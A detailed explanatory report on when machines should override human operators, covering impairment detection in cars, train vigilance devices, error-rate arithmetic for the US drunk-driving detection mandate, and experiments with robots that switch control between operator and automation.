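Breath and touch sensors measure alcohol concentration, while the camera system infers impairment from its effects. An engineer can check a measured concentration against another instrument or a blood sample. The camera system's inference is harder to check because tiredness can produce some of the same signs as alcohol. NHTSA points out that the distinction matters because a vehicle's safety system might help a drowsy driver pay attention again but cannot make a drunk driver sober.

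Inference has one advantage. It starts from behaviour, which may be closer to what a takeover rule is about. Two people with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 do not drive equally badly, and some driving skills suffer at lower concentrations. On average, though, alcohol concentration is strongly linked to worse driving. NHTSA estimates that alcohol helped to cause 94% of the crashes in which at least one driver was at or above the limit.

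The legal alcohol limit also removes the need to prove that a particular driver is impaired, because anyone above it is barred from driving, however well they can drive. A takeover rule that used the same limit would therefore do little wrong to someone who was over it, and the remaining danger is a faulty measurement. Road law may not apply to the operator of an inspection robot, but an employer could set a similar limit.

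Blood alcohol concentration also changes unusually slowly. It falls by roughly 0.015 grams per decilitre an hour, so someone at 0.12 needs more than two and a half hours to get back to 0.08. A robot could therefore measure it once and rely on the result for some time, which it could not do with workload or anger.

The technology is not ready for cars sold to the public, however. In 2008, NHTSA and the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, a non-profit organisation, began the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS) programme to develop breath and touch sensors that other companies could license. According to NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), several states were running test vehicles by February 2026 with directed-breath sensors that detect the presence of alcohol, but no production vehicle could passively measure whether the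 driver was at or above 0.08.

In 2021 Congress gave NHTSA three years to issue a rule requiring new passenger vehicles to detect impairment passively and then prevent or limit driving. NHTSA has not yet issued the rule, partly because it considers the error rate near the legal limit too high. The February report gives no date for the rule.

US law also requires the compliance test to be objective, meaning that a manufacturer can know with certainty whether a vehicle will pass. For breath sensors, NHTSA has built a prototype device that simulates a drunk person's breath and can repeat it or vary it predictably. Camera-based systems would need further test tools. The European Commission concluded that no programmable machine could fully test drowsiness warning systems, so manufacturers need human participants.

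Even with a perfect alcohol sensor, designers would still have to decide what a car should do if a drunk driver is already on the road. NHTSA thinks that preventing the car from setting off is probably effective, but warns that stopping it in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. Alcohol detection is therefore easier to use for deciding who may start driving than for taking control during a journey. Stopping is less of a problem for a robot in a corridor, which can usually do so safely.

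### Unresponsiveness

Railways have long used devices that act when a driver stops responding. The simplest is the dead-man's control, a pedal or handle that the driver must hold in place. If the driver lets go, the train brakes. The design works only if someone who collapses releases the control.

On 31 January 2003 this assumption failed near Waterfall, on the southern edge of Sydney. The Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident found that the driver had suffered a heart attack and that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal in place. The train reached about 117 km/h and derailed on a curve with a 60 km/h limit, killing the driver and six passengers. A guard at the rear could have applied the emergency brake but did not. In 2005 the inquiry, led by Peter McInerney, recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against an incapacitated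 driver.

The pedal was a poor test because an unconscious person could pass it by not moving. A vigilance device avoids this problem by requiring a new action. A light or buzzer periodically prompts the driver to press a button, and the train brakes if the driver doesn't respond. On many trains, using another control also restarts the timer, so busy drivers get fewer prompts.

The disadvantage is delay. If prompts come T seconds apart and the driver has R seconds to answer each one, a driver who collapses just after answering will go undetected for

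T + R

seconds, and the average delay is T/2 + R. With a prompt every 60 seconds and 10 seconds to answer, the longest delay is 70 seconds and the average 40. At the speed of the Waterfall train, 70 seconds is almost 2.3 kilometres. More frequent prompts would shorten the delay but interrupt the driver more often. Drivers may also learn to press the button almost automatically, so an answer shows that they are conscious but does not show that they are watching the track.

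Some fit drivers will miss a prompt because they are talking or dealing with a fault, and escalating alerts give them more chances to respond before the machine acts. Tesla's owner's manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes such a sequence for a system that steers the car under the driver's supervision. A camera checks whether the driver is paying attention, and the car sometimes asks for a slight turning force on the steering wheel. If the driver repeatedly ignores the prompts, the warnings escalate and the system becomes unavailable for the rest of the drive. If the driver still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its warning flashers and pulls over.

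In July 2026 this sequence appears to have failed on the Trans-Canada Highway in British Columbia. A passenger in another car filmed a Tesla travelling at about 100 km/h with its driver slumped to one side, apparently asleep. Electrek's *Tesla driver caught asleep at 100 km/h* reports that two children were in the car and attributes the failure to the driver's large sunglasses. It quotes Tesla's manual as stating that camera monitoring "will not be activated" when sunglasses cover the driver's eyes. The car then relies on detecting force on the wheel, which a resting arm or slumped body can supply. If that happened here, the wheel sensor had the same weakness as the Waterfall pedal.

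The explanation is plausible but unproven, since Electrek inferred it from the video, not the car's data. An August 2026 copy of the manual chapter says the opposite, that the camera does not need a full view of the eyes and continues to monitor a driver wearing sunglasses. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD attention monitoring system also checks for handheld devices* dates this change to September 2024. CleanTechnica's *Asleep Behind The Wheel Of A Tesla Using FSD?* (2026) quotes the trade publication Electrive, which pointed out that the monitoring might have failed, the driver might have bypassed it, or the video might show only a brief moment, in which case the car might not have reached the end of its warnings. MobileSyrup's *RCMP investigating B.C. Tesla driver who was seemingly asleep on the highway* reports that the police were investigating.

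KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* describes another apparent miss. In October a 22-year-old man whose Tesla had crashed into a patrol car told the authorities that he had fallen asleep while it was in self-driving mode. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) mentions a news report that had collected 43 videos of sleeping Tesla drivers. Such videos suggest that the monitoring misses some people, but they cannot show its sensitivity, because they leave out the drivers whom the warnings wake up.

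People can also defeat monitoring on purpose. Electrek reports that some drivers in China mount a plastic doll's head near the mirror so that the camera detects a face looking forward. A prompt that required a particular answer at an unpredictable moment would be harder to defeat than a camera that detects faces or a steering wheel that only detects weight.

### Four tests of an objective criterion

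These cases suggest four conditions that a criterion should meet before a machine uses it to override someone:

1. **A defined state.** Different observers with the same information should agree on whether the operator is in it. They can agree that a concentration is above 0.08 or that no answer came within ten seconds, but they may disagree about whether a driver with closed eyes was asleep.
2. **A known link to performance.** Designers need to know roughly how much worse people drive in that state, since otherwise they cannot estimate H1, the expected loss if an impaired operator drives.
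3. **A repeatable test.** An inspector should be able to give the detector the same input twice and compare the results, as NHTSA intends to do with artificial breath.
4. **Immediate disproof.** A fit operator should be able to show at once that the machine is wrong, while there is still time for the correction to matter.

| Criterion | Defined state | Known link to performance | Repeatable test | Immediate disproof |
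|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness, from eyes or steering | Partly, through self-ratings | Clear for sleep, less so at level 8 | Only with human participants | No |
| Alcohol, measured | Yes | Yes, on average | In development for breath sensors | Only through a separate test |
| Alcohol, inferred by camera | No agreed signs | Depends on the signs used | Not yet | No |
| No answer to a prompt | Yes | Clear if the operator is incapacitated | Yes | Yes |

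An unanswered prompt is the best criterion, although it does not indicate impaired performance when a fit operator is simply too busy to reply. It is also the only one of the four that lets operators disprove a finding of impairment without a further test, because they can answer the next alert. Someone with naturally low eyelids cannot raise them on request, and a sober driver cannot correct a faulty alcohol reading by insisting that it is wrong. A machine that relies on passive sensors would have to add an active test, such as having the driver blow into a second instrument.

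An answer disproves only some kinds of impairment, however. An unconscious operator cannot give one, so a deliberate response practically rules out unconsciousness. A drunk operator usually can. Suppose that 99% of sober operators and 95% of drunk ones would answer a prompt, and that the robot has estimated a 20% chance that its operator is drunk. After an answer, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.99)

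or about 19%, so the robot has learned almost nothing about alcohol. A harder task could reveal more. Sleep researchers often measure how quickly people press a button when a light appears and count the slow responses, but the standard version takes ten minutes. An operator who wants to steer around a hole cannot wait that long.

Unresponsiveness best meets the four tests, but it supports only a limited override. Leaving an unresponsive operator in charge has the same expected loss as having nobody drive, and even a robot that can only stop will usually do better. But an operator who asks for control is responding, so the override should then end, though perhaps gradually, because people who have just woken up are often slow and confused for a while. Alcohol is the stronger ground for refusing such a request, because an operator can ask for control while still drunk.

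A robot could also use a passive sensor only to decide when to send a prompt. If its camera detected drooping eyelids, the robot would ask the operator to press a button and would take over only if the operator didn't respond. A fit operator could then dismiss a false alarm with one button press. Sunglasses that hid the operator's eyes would matter less if the robot also sent prompts at regular intervals.

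## How many fit operators would be overridden by mistake?

If a robot acts on its detector alone, without first prompting the operator, the number of fit operators it overrides depends on the detector's specificity and on the base rate of impairment. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and operators are impaired on 2% of robot runs. In 1,000 runs, 20 have an impaired operator, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 runs with a fit operator. Only 18 of the 67 flags, about 27%, are correct, although the detector classifies 95% of all runs correctly.

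In general, the chance that a flagged operator is really impaired is

b × Se / (b × Se + (1 − b) × (1 − Sp))

where b is the base rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. When b is small, there are so many fit operators that even a low error rate among them produces more flags than all the impaired operators together.

### The arithmetic for American drivers

In Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, Congress directed NHTSA to require such a detector in every new passenger car. It could monitor how the driver performs, measure whether blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both.

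In its February 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year, from a 2022 survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver. The table shows what would happen if every car made one decision per trip, with equal sensitivity and specificity.

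| Sensitivity and specificity | Impaired trips missed | Sober trips flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.3 million | 2.3 billion | 5% |
| 99.9% | 127,000 | 227 million | 36% |
| 99.99% | 13,000 | 23 million | 85% |

At 99.9% accuracy, the cars would catch nearly all of the 127 million impaired trips but would also stop or restrict 227 million sober ones. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year would be locked out by mistake about once a year. NHTSA has not decided how accurate the technology must be, but it knows of none that is claimed to come close to 99.9%.

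NHTSA writes that 99.9% accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers missed. It does not show the calculation, and a 0.1% error rate over 227 billion trips would produce 227 million errors, well above that range. Limiting false positives to even 10 million would require a specificity of about 99.996%.

Errors in measuring alcohol may not be spread evenly over all sober trips. If a sensor's readings scatter around the true concentration with a standard deviation of 0.005 grams per decilitre, a driver at 0.075 would get a reading of 0.08 or more about 16% of the time, a driver at 0.07 about 2% of the time, and one who had drunk nothing practically never. In its December 2024 report, NHTSA also counts drivers who are impaired but below the legal limit as false positives, so many of the people wrongly stopped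 might have been drinking. Setting the trigger at 0.09 would spare nearly all drivers at 0.075, but it would miss most of those at 0.085, and Section 24220 refers to the legal limit. A camera that infers impairment could make different errors, such as flagging people who are tired.

The two estimates are also not directly comparable, because they come from different years and methods, the second covers the first year of the pandemic, and an episode of impaired driving may include more than one trip. If impaired trips were three times as common as the estimate suggests, 63% of flags would be correct at 99.9% accuracy, instead of 36%. But about 227 million sober trips would still be flagged, because nearly all trips are sober.

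Overall accuracy can hide these errors. A car that had no detector and treated every driver as sober would classify more than 99.9% of trips correctly, so it would pass a standard that required only 99.9% accuracy. Regulators therefore need to set separate requirements for sensitivity and specificity.

### Checking again every minute

The table assumes one decision per trip, which suits a sensor that checks the driver before the car moves. A system that monitors driving has to keep deciding, and each decision is another chance to make a mistake. If the chance of a false positive is f per minute and the minutes are independent, the chance of at least one in n minutes is

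1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For an inspection robot with f = 0.1% and an operator on an eight-hour shift, n is 480 and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 38%. Over 20 shifts, a fit operator would face nearly ten false alarms on average. Keeping the chance to 1% per shift would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 48,000 per minute. A specificity figure therefore means little without a unit of time. If the 99.9% in the table applied to each minute of a 20-minute car journey, cars would wrongly flag about 4.5 billion sober trips a year instead of 227 million.

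In practice, errors in different minutes are rarely independent. Low sun that confuses a camera at 9:00 will probably still confuse it at 9:01. This correlation bunches the wrongly flagged minutes together but doesn't change their average number, which stays at 0.48 per shift. If false positives always came in ten-minute blocks, the chance that a shift contains one would fall from 38% to about 5%, but an affected operator would lose control for ten minutes instead of one.

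In the extreme case, the error depends entirely on the person. The detector flags the same one fit operator in every thousand during every minute of every shift, and never flags the other 999. The per-minute error rate is still 0.1%, but that operator cannot use the robot.

Designers often try to remove false alarms by requiring several positive readings in a row, as Teo and colleagues did with their workload index. If errors are independent and each reading has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of three consecutive errors is one in a billion. But this requirement does almost nothing to prevent a false alarm when the errors continue for ten minutes.

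Correlation also weakens the main benefit of repeated checks, the extra chances to catch an impaired operator. A detector that catches half of impaired operators each minute would catch 97% within five minutes if its misses were independent. But if it misses someone because of their sunglasses, it will probably keep missing them.

### Requiring two detectors to agree

A designer could add a second detector and let the machine act only if both flag the operator. If each has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and their errors are independent, both will flag an impaired operator about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and a fit operator 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). The combined specificity is therefore 99.99%. If the machine instead acts when either detector flags the operator, sensitivity rises to 99.75% but specificity falls to about 98%.

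Independence here means that among fit operators, an error by one detector makes an error by the other no more likely, and that the same holds for misses among impaired operators. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both detectors wrongly flag a fit operator is

f² + ρ × f × (1 − f)

where f is each detector's false-positive rate. With f = 1%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises this chance from 0.01% to 0.109%, or about elevenfold. The next table applies these figures to American car trips.

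| Rule | Impaired trips missed | Sober trips flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 6.4 million | 2.3 billion | 5% |
| Either of two, independent | 0.3 million | 4.5 billion | 3% |
| Both of two, independent | 12.4 million | 23 million | 83% |
| Both of two, correlation 0.1 | 11.8 million | 247 million | 32% |

Requiring agreement is still a large improvement when errors are slightly correlated, but much of the benefit on paper has gone.

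Detectors' errors are usually correlated because they have common causes. Two programs that use the same camera will both be less accurate in poor light, and two programs trained on the same labels may learn the same mistakes. Detectors that rely on different signals should do better. NHTSA's 2024 report describes two prototypes that combine breath alcohol and sweat with camera-based measures. It calls such hybrid systems promising, but their effectiveness is unknown. The review of 331 technologies that the report drew on found no commercial product of any type that could identify alcohol impairment during driving.

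Even a breath sensor and a camera can fail together. When a sober person drives three drunk friends home at 2 a.m., the sensor could pick up alcohol on the friends' breath, and the camera could misclassify the driver's tired eyes as a sign of drunkenness, especially in dim light. The two errors have different causes but occur on the same trips, which road-safety campaigns encourage.

A machine could also use the second test only when the first flags the operator. If cars flagged 227 million sober trips a year and then offered the driver a separate breath test that cleared 99% of sober people, drivers would still be locked out on about 2.3 million of those trips and delayed by perhaps a minute on the rest. This works well only if whatever causes the first sensor's error does not also affect the second, but blowing directly into an instrument should at least reduce the effect of passengers'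 breath. Section 24220 requires the initial detection to be passive, and its definition of the technology does not mention a follow-up test.

### Unequal error rates

A detector's false-positive rate can be much higher for some people than the average. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of trips by the 2% of sober drivers who have a certain medical condition, and 0.1% of trips by the rest. Its overall specificity is still 99.8%, but the drivers with the condition receive about half of all false flags. One who makes 1,000 trips a year is locked out about 50 times, compared with once for other drivers.

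A medical condition could make a fit operator fail an impairment check. Ptosis, a drooping of the upper eyelid, could look like drowsiness on camera. Parkinson's disease reduces facial movement and blinking, and a tremor could make steering or joystick commands irregular. Some people with severe lung disease cannot blow long enough for existing breath testers. CarPro's *The Truth About the Proposed Vehicle Kill Switch* asks whether cold medicine or allergies could also cause false readings.

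These are reasons to test, but it is unclear how large the differences in error rates would be because neither of NHTSA's two reports gives separate figures for people with medical conditions or disabilities.

Related technologies have shown large differences between groups. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. The programs were wrong about up to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, are more likely to overestimate it in people with dark skin. Touch sensors for alcohol also shine light into the finger, but they measure something different, so they may or may not have the same problem.

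Small trials are unlikely to reveal such differences. The EU standard for drowsiness warnings requires at least ten test drivers. If 2% of drivers have a condition that confuses the detector, a random group of ten has an 82% chance of including none of them. A trial would need about 150 drivers for a 95% chance of including at least one. Measuring the error rate among these drivers requires far more data. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 independent tests without a single error, and would need another 3,000 for each group it wanted to check.

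Calibrating the detector to each person would help someone whose eyelids always droop, but it would be less help to someone whose symptoms vary from day to day. Letting people choose another test would be more reliable. A driver the camera repeatedly misjudges could use a breath sensor, and one who cannot blow hard enough could use a touch sensor.

### The "kill switch" dispute

Opponents of Section 24220 call the technology a "kill switch". Scott Perry, a Republican congressman, has introduced a bill to repeal the mandate. In a post quoted in Dallas Express' *Ready for Your Next Car to Decide If You’re Too Impaired* (2026), he objects that the mandate would shut down people's cars without due process. A column in Blaze Media adds that federal law provides no appeal, no time limit on a lockout and no review by a human.

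Supporters reply that the name "kill switch" is misleading. Emily Thomas, a safety specialist quoted in Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (2026), denies that there is any government-controlled switch. Robert Strassburger, who heads the industry coalition developing alcohol sensors with NHTSA, has said that the law gives no one, including the police, access to a vehicle's data or control of its technology. California Globe, which quotes him, replies that a system able to stop a moving car is a kill switch, and that somebody must have access to it to update the software.

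Part of this disagreement is about words. Section 24220 requires the car to respond to its own detector, and its definition of the technology does not mention remote control by officials. But a sober driver whose car wrongly disables itself is stranded whether or not anyone else can disable it. The law also does not specify how severe the response would be. According to Kelley Blue Book's *NHTSA’s New ‘Kill Switch’ Law Approaches Key Deadline* (2026), a car might not start, or it might only limit its speed.

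Privacy is a separate concern, and some supporters of driver monitoring share it. Justin Brookman, who directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, wants the sensors to collect only what they need and to keep the data in the car. Brookman fears that people will otherwise avoid cars with these systems or try to defeat the monitoring.

The case for the mandate rests on the number of deaths. According to Consumer Reports, drunk-driving crashes killed 11,904 people in 2024, and Kelley Blue Book cites an estimate by Mothers Against Drunk Driving that the law could save more than 10,000 lives a year. That would mean preventing at least 84% of those deaths, which could happen only after many years because the rule would apply only to new cars and older ones would stay on the road.

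The technology can be worth using even if few of its flags are correct. NHTSA puts the full cost to society of one road death at about $14.1 million. If the technology eventually prevented 10,000 deaths and wrongly stopped 227 million trips a year, its benefits would outweigh the harm to sober drivers as long as the average wrongful stop cost less than about $620. Many wrongful stops, such as one that delays a trip to the shops, would cost far less. With 99% specificity, there would be ten times as many wrongful stops, and the limit would fall to about $62.

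The calculation leaves out the price of the equipment, the injuries it would prevent, and W, the wrong of overriding a competent person. An average also hides rare but disastrous stops, such as when a sober parent is driving a sick child to hospital, and the repeated stops of a driver whom the detector always misjudges. Letting drivers quickly prove that they are fit to drive would reduce all these harms, so the critics' objection that there is no appeal is stronger than the claim about government control.

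### The law in late 2026

Section 24220 remains in force, but no car has to comply with it until NHTSA issues a rule. NHTSA has missed its original three-year deadline, and Consumer Reports calculates that the longest extension the law allows would end on 15 November 2027. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reports that NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule as of 24 October 2026.

Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026) reports that an amendment to stop the mandate by Thomas Massie, another Republican, failed in the House by 164 votes to 268. In May 2026 Perry tried to repeal the provision through a large transport bill, but the committee rejected his amendment by 37 votes to 27, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250*. Perry said he would try again on the House floor, but by late July the bill had made no further progress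 there (Holland & Knight, 2026).

Opponents did better with a spending bill, which the House Appropriations Committee approved by 34 votes to 27 on 4 June. The bill would block funds for developing the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). The mandate would remain law, but NHTSA could not carry it out. Congress then postponed its decisions on both spending and transport through a stopgap law, signed on 2 September, that extended existing programmes until 11 December, as AASHTO Journal's *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov’t Funding* (2026) reports.

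Manufacturers may adopt the technology without a rule requiring it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, plans to add features that address risky behaviour, such as impaired driving, to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. NHTSA is considering including information about impaired-driving technology in its programme for rating new cars.

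## What happened when robots were allowed to take control from their operators?

A robot can take control when it measures poor progress on the task, without first classifying its operator as drunk, tired or stressed. Experiments with human operators show when people accept such a takeover and when they undo it.

### A switch triggered by slow progress

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, describe the Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher, a program that switches a robot between two levels of autonomy. In teleoperation, the operator steers with a joypad. In autonomous mode, the operator clicks a destination on a map and the robot drives itself there. Either the operator or the switcher may change the level at any time.

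The "expert" is a route planner, not a person. Its map leaves out unexpected obstacles, and it continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination. The switcher subtracts the robot's real speed from this ideal:

eₜ = s_E − s_R

where s_E is the planner's speed and s_R the robot's. A brief error may only mean that the robot has slowed for a corner, so the switcher smooths the readings:

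Eₜ = α × eₜ + (1 − α) × Eₜ₋₁

With α = 0.06, each new reading contributes 6% to the smoothed error and the previous smoothed value contributes 94%. If the robot stands still, the raw error is 0.1 metres per second, because the planner never commands more acceleration than the robot can achieve. If the smoothed error starts at zero, it takes 20 readings to exceed 0.07, the limit in the first version.

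Chiou and colleagues replayed an earlier experiment in which only the operators could switch, and chose the values of both numbers that best reproduced the operators' decisions. The first version still switched far too often in a pilot test. The final version sorts errors into overlapping small, medium and large ranges. It switches only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing, since an operator who is backing up is probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

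The switcher gives control to the operator if the automation gets stuck, and to the automation if the operator neglects the robot. It uses no bodily measures such as heart rate or brain signals, so it is not a state trigger. It is not a danger trigger either, because it can act when no accident is near.

The switcher measures how badly the current driver is doing but does not estimate how well the other would do. In the threshold formula, that would mean acting without a value for M, the robot's own expected loss. Chiou and colleagues explicitly assume that whoever receives control can correct the problem. They also assume that the operator is willing to accept the change.

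### Results in simulation and with a real robot

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot across an arena and back. In one area, artificial noise in the robot's laser scanner made the automation drive badly. In another, the experimenters distracted the operator with ten cards, each showing two objects, and asked whether the objects were identical or mirror images. They told participants to give the cards priority and to drive only if they could manage both. The experiment did not test operators who were exhausted or ill.

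In the second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search three areas of a university building for hazard signs and "victims". A toy meerkat stood for a living person and a teddy bear for a dead one. After each area, they sketched their findings and the robot's route on a floor plan. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

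| Who could change the level of autonomy | Completion time (s) | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Switches per run | Of these, by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: operator only | 419 | 44 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Simulation: operator or robot | 374 | 33 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Simulation: robot only | 392 | 29 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Real robot: nobody (joypad only) | 366 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Real robot: operator only | 328 | 26 | 9.1 | 0 |
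| Real robot: operator or robot | 350 | 30 | 15.1 | 3.4 |

In simulation, mixed initiative was significantly faster than human initiative, by 44 seconds (p < 0.01). Participants also finished the cards in 34.5 seconds instead of 40, about as fast as when they did nothing else. But the figures for human initiative came from the same people seven months earlier, so they had more practice when they used mixed initiative, a problem Chiou and colleagues acknowledge. The switcher made only about one switch per run, and none for four participants. It may have helped partly by reassuring people. One participant said that if they neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful".

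Comparing mixed initiative with robot initiative, where only the switcher could change the level, is fairer. Participants did both in the same experiment and in varying order. Taking away the operator's button slowed runs by 18 seconds, or about 5% (p < 0.01). It also made the work feel slightly easier (p = 0.05), perhaps because people no longer had to think about when to switch.

With the real robot, the advantage of mixed over human initiative disappeared. Operators were 38 seconds faster when they could switch for themselves than when they had only a joypad (p < 0.01). Mixed initiative fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The order of conditions varied here too, so practice cannot explain the result. However, a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate benefit or harm.

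### Conflicts for control

Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result mainly to conflicts for control, in which the operator and the robot repeatedly undo each other's switches. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or moved the robot to light it better. Others struggled to get past the box in the doorway. The planner's goal was still the centre of the room, so the switcher registered poor progress and switched to autonomous mode. The operators then switched back because they had not finished.

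The switcher had to wait a couple of seconds after each change before acting again, but the conflicts lasted longer than that. Participants said they generally trusted the switcher, but many felt unable to drive freely. Some thought it was redundant because they could easily do the switching themselves.

Runs in which the robot made more switches also took longer (r = 0.68). The data cannot show whether the conflicts slowed people down or whether people who were slow for other reasons triggered the switcher more often.

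These takeovers wrongly removed control from fit operators, under a rule that did not assess their physical or mental state. A performance trigger does not require inferring stress from sweat, but it does require a model of what the operator is trying to do. The planner's model, like that of Milli and colleagues' simulated robot, omitted something that people cared about.

Operators do not always have good reasons for taking control, however. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which covers 16 search-and-rescue missions with real robots, includes interviews about why operators took over. One operator cited unfinished parts of the mission and something a robot could not do, but also "panic". Mood also played a part. A robot that always yielded control would sometimes yield it to a panicking operator, and a system that switches control based only on speed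 cannot distinguish panic from good judgement.

### Adding attention and intent

Panagopoulos and colleagues tried to reduce conflicts by giving the switcher more information about the operator. A webcam tracks the angle of the operator's head to estimate whether they are watching the screen. A second program estimates where the operator wants to go, using the robot's distance and angle to each possible destination. The switcher then applies its rules in order of priority:

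1. If the operator is looking away and the robot is driving itself, it continues to do so.
2. If the operator is looking away while the robot is moving under manual control, the robot takes over.
3. If the operator is looking away, has manual control and does not seem to be exploring an object of interest, the robot takes over even if it is standing still.
4. If the operator is exploring under manual control, they keep it, however slow their progress.
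5. Otherwise the original rules about progress apply.

The fourth rule would protect the person inspecting a hazard sign. The second rule comes close to refusing to let the operator take control, because an operator who took control while looking away would lose it again once the robot moved. They could correct this at once by looking at the screen, but the rule can still wrongly affect people who look away for a good reason, such as checking a paper map.

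Thirteen people tried both the original and the hierarchical switcher in a simulated disaster site. With the hierarchical switcher, conflicts over control fell by about half. Collisions fell from 1.23 per run to 0.23, and ten participants had none, compared with five using the original. (The paper reports p = 0.23 for collisions, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.023, so 0.23 is probably a misprint.) Participants blamed most of their collisions on the conflicts, saying the robot kept taking over while they were trying to steer through narrow spaces. If they were right, a robot that keeps taking control can cause the accidents it is meant to prevent.

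The experiment changed attention and intent together, so it does not show which of them helped. The hierarchical switcher was better than its predecessor, but the experiment does not show whether it was better than leaving the decision to the operator, because there was no condition in which only the operator could switch.

### Predicting where the automation will fail

The original switcher reacts after progress has dropped. Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, tested one that acts beforehand. It divides the planned route into segments and chooses for each one the level of autonomy a that gives the highest value of

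H(F, a)

where F is the set of hazards in the segment, such as uneven ground or laser noise, and H is the expected "robot health", a score for how well the robot is functioning. The scores came from earlier simulations. For the experiment, the researchers programmed in which hazards each segment contained, whereas a robot in a real ruin would have to recognise them.

This rule depends on the terrain and ignores the operator's condition. It comes closer than the original switcher to estimating how well the robot would drive. It also led to more human control, with operators driving manually 45% of the time, compared with 36% under the original.

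The next table shows the results of both successors. The two studies used different routes, so the figures are comparable only within each study.

| Average per run | Original (13 people) | Hierarchical (same 13) | Original (14 people) | Predictive (same 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Conflicts reported by operators | 9.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
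| All switches | 28.2 | 16.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| Completion time (s) | 283 | 272 | 171 | 178 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 44 | 40 | 50 | 47 |

Both successors reduced conflicts significantly, but neither made people significantly faster or lowered their workload. With the predictive switcher, participants also took longer to answer questions in a secondary task (10.4 seconds versus 7.9), probably because they spent more time driving. Nine of the 14 would still choose it for a new environment, four had no preference, and one preferred the original.

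One participant said that the original switcher made silly mistakes that were easy to notice, whereas the predictive switcher might make "smarter mistakes" that were harder to detect. Operators can reverse only the errors they notice, so fewer conflicts could mean either that the robot made better decisions or that people questioned them less. Most participants said they trusted the predictive switcher's decisions more, but the robot's average health was about the same with both switchers, so the experiment does not show whether that trust was justified.

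### Who should start the switch?

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2025) compared switches started by the human with switches started by the robot in a simulated office. Participants either drove the robot or monitored it remotely, while also doing a secondary task. When the robot started the switches, participants worked more efficiently and with a lower workload, but were less aware of what was happening around the robot than when they started the switches themselves.

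An operator who has lost track of the robot will probably drive worse on getting control back. A robot that often took control could therefore make a fit operator look impaired, and it might then take control again because of the poor driving.

One argument for robot-initiated switching is that people do not switch when they should. Jiang and Odom (2018), in *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, cite earlier research in which operators rarely changed the level of autonomy even when it would have helped. By contrast, Chiou and colleagues' participants switched about ten times per run, apparently more often than the task required. How often they switched was unrelated to their performance. People who switched often under human initiative also did so under mixed initiative, and Chiou and colleagues suspect that personality plays a large part.

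How much a takeover helps also depends on the operator's skill. Jiang and Odom simulated both the operators and a search for ten victims in which the robot could seize control when its operator spent too long in one place. The "novice" drove in random directions, the "expert" knew where the victims were, and the "intermediate" operator did each half of the time. Over 30 runs, letting the robot seize control improved the search for the novice (p = 0.0025) and the intermediate operator (p = 0.027). It made no significant difference for the expert (p = 0.565), whom the robot rarely interrupted.

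This fits the threshold formula, but the simulated operators could not resent or resist a takeover, or know something the robot had missed. Jiang and Odom did not study trust, and they note that seizing control could damage it.

### When operators could not switch back

Operators in the mixed-initiative experiments could reverse the robot's changes of control, so the experiments provide little evidence about what would happen if a robot locked its operator out. Chiou and colleagues' robot-initiative condition removed the operator's button, but the robot returned control when its own progress was poor. Participants had no way to ask for control, so nobody knows how often they would have asked or how a refusal would have affected them.

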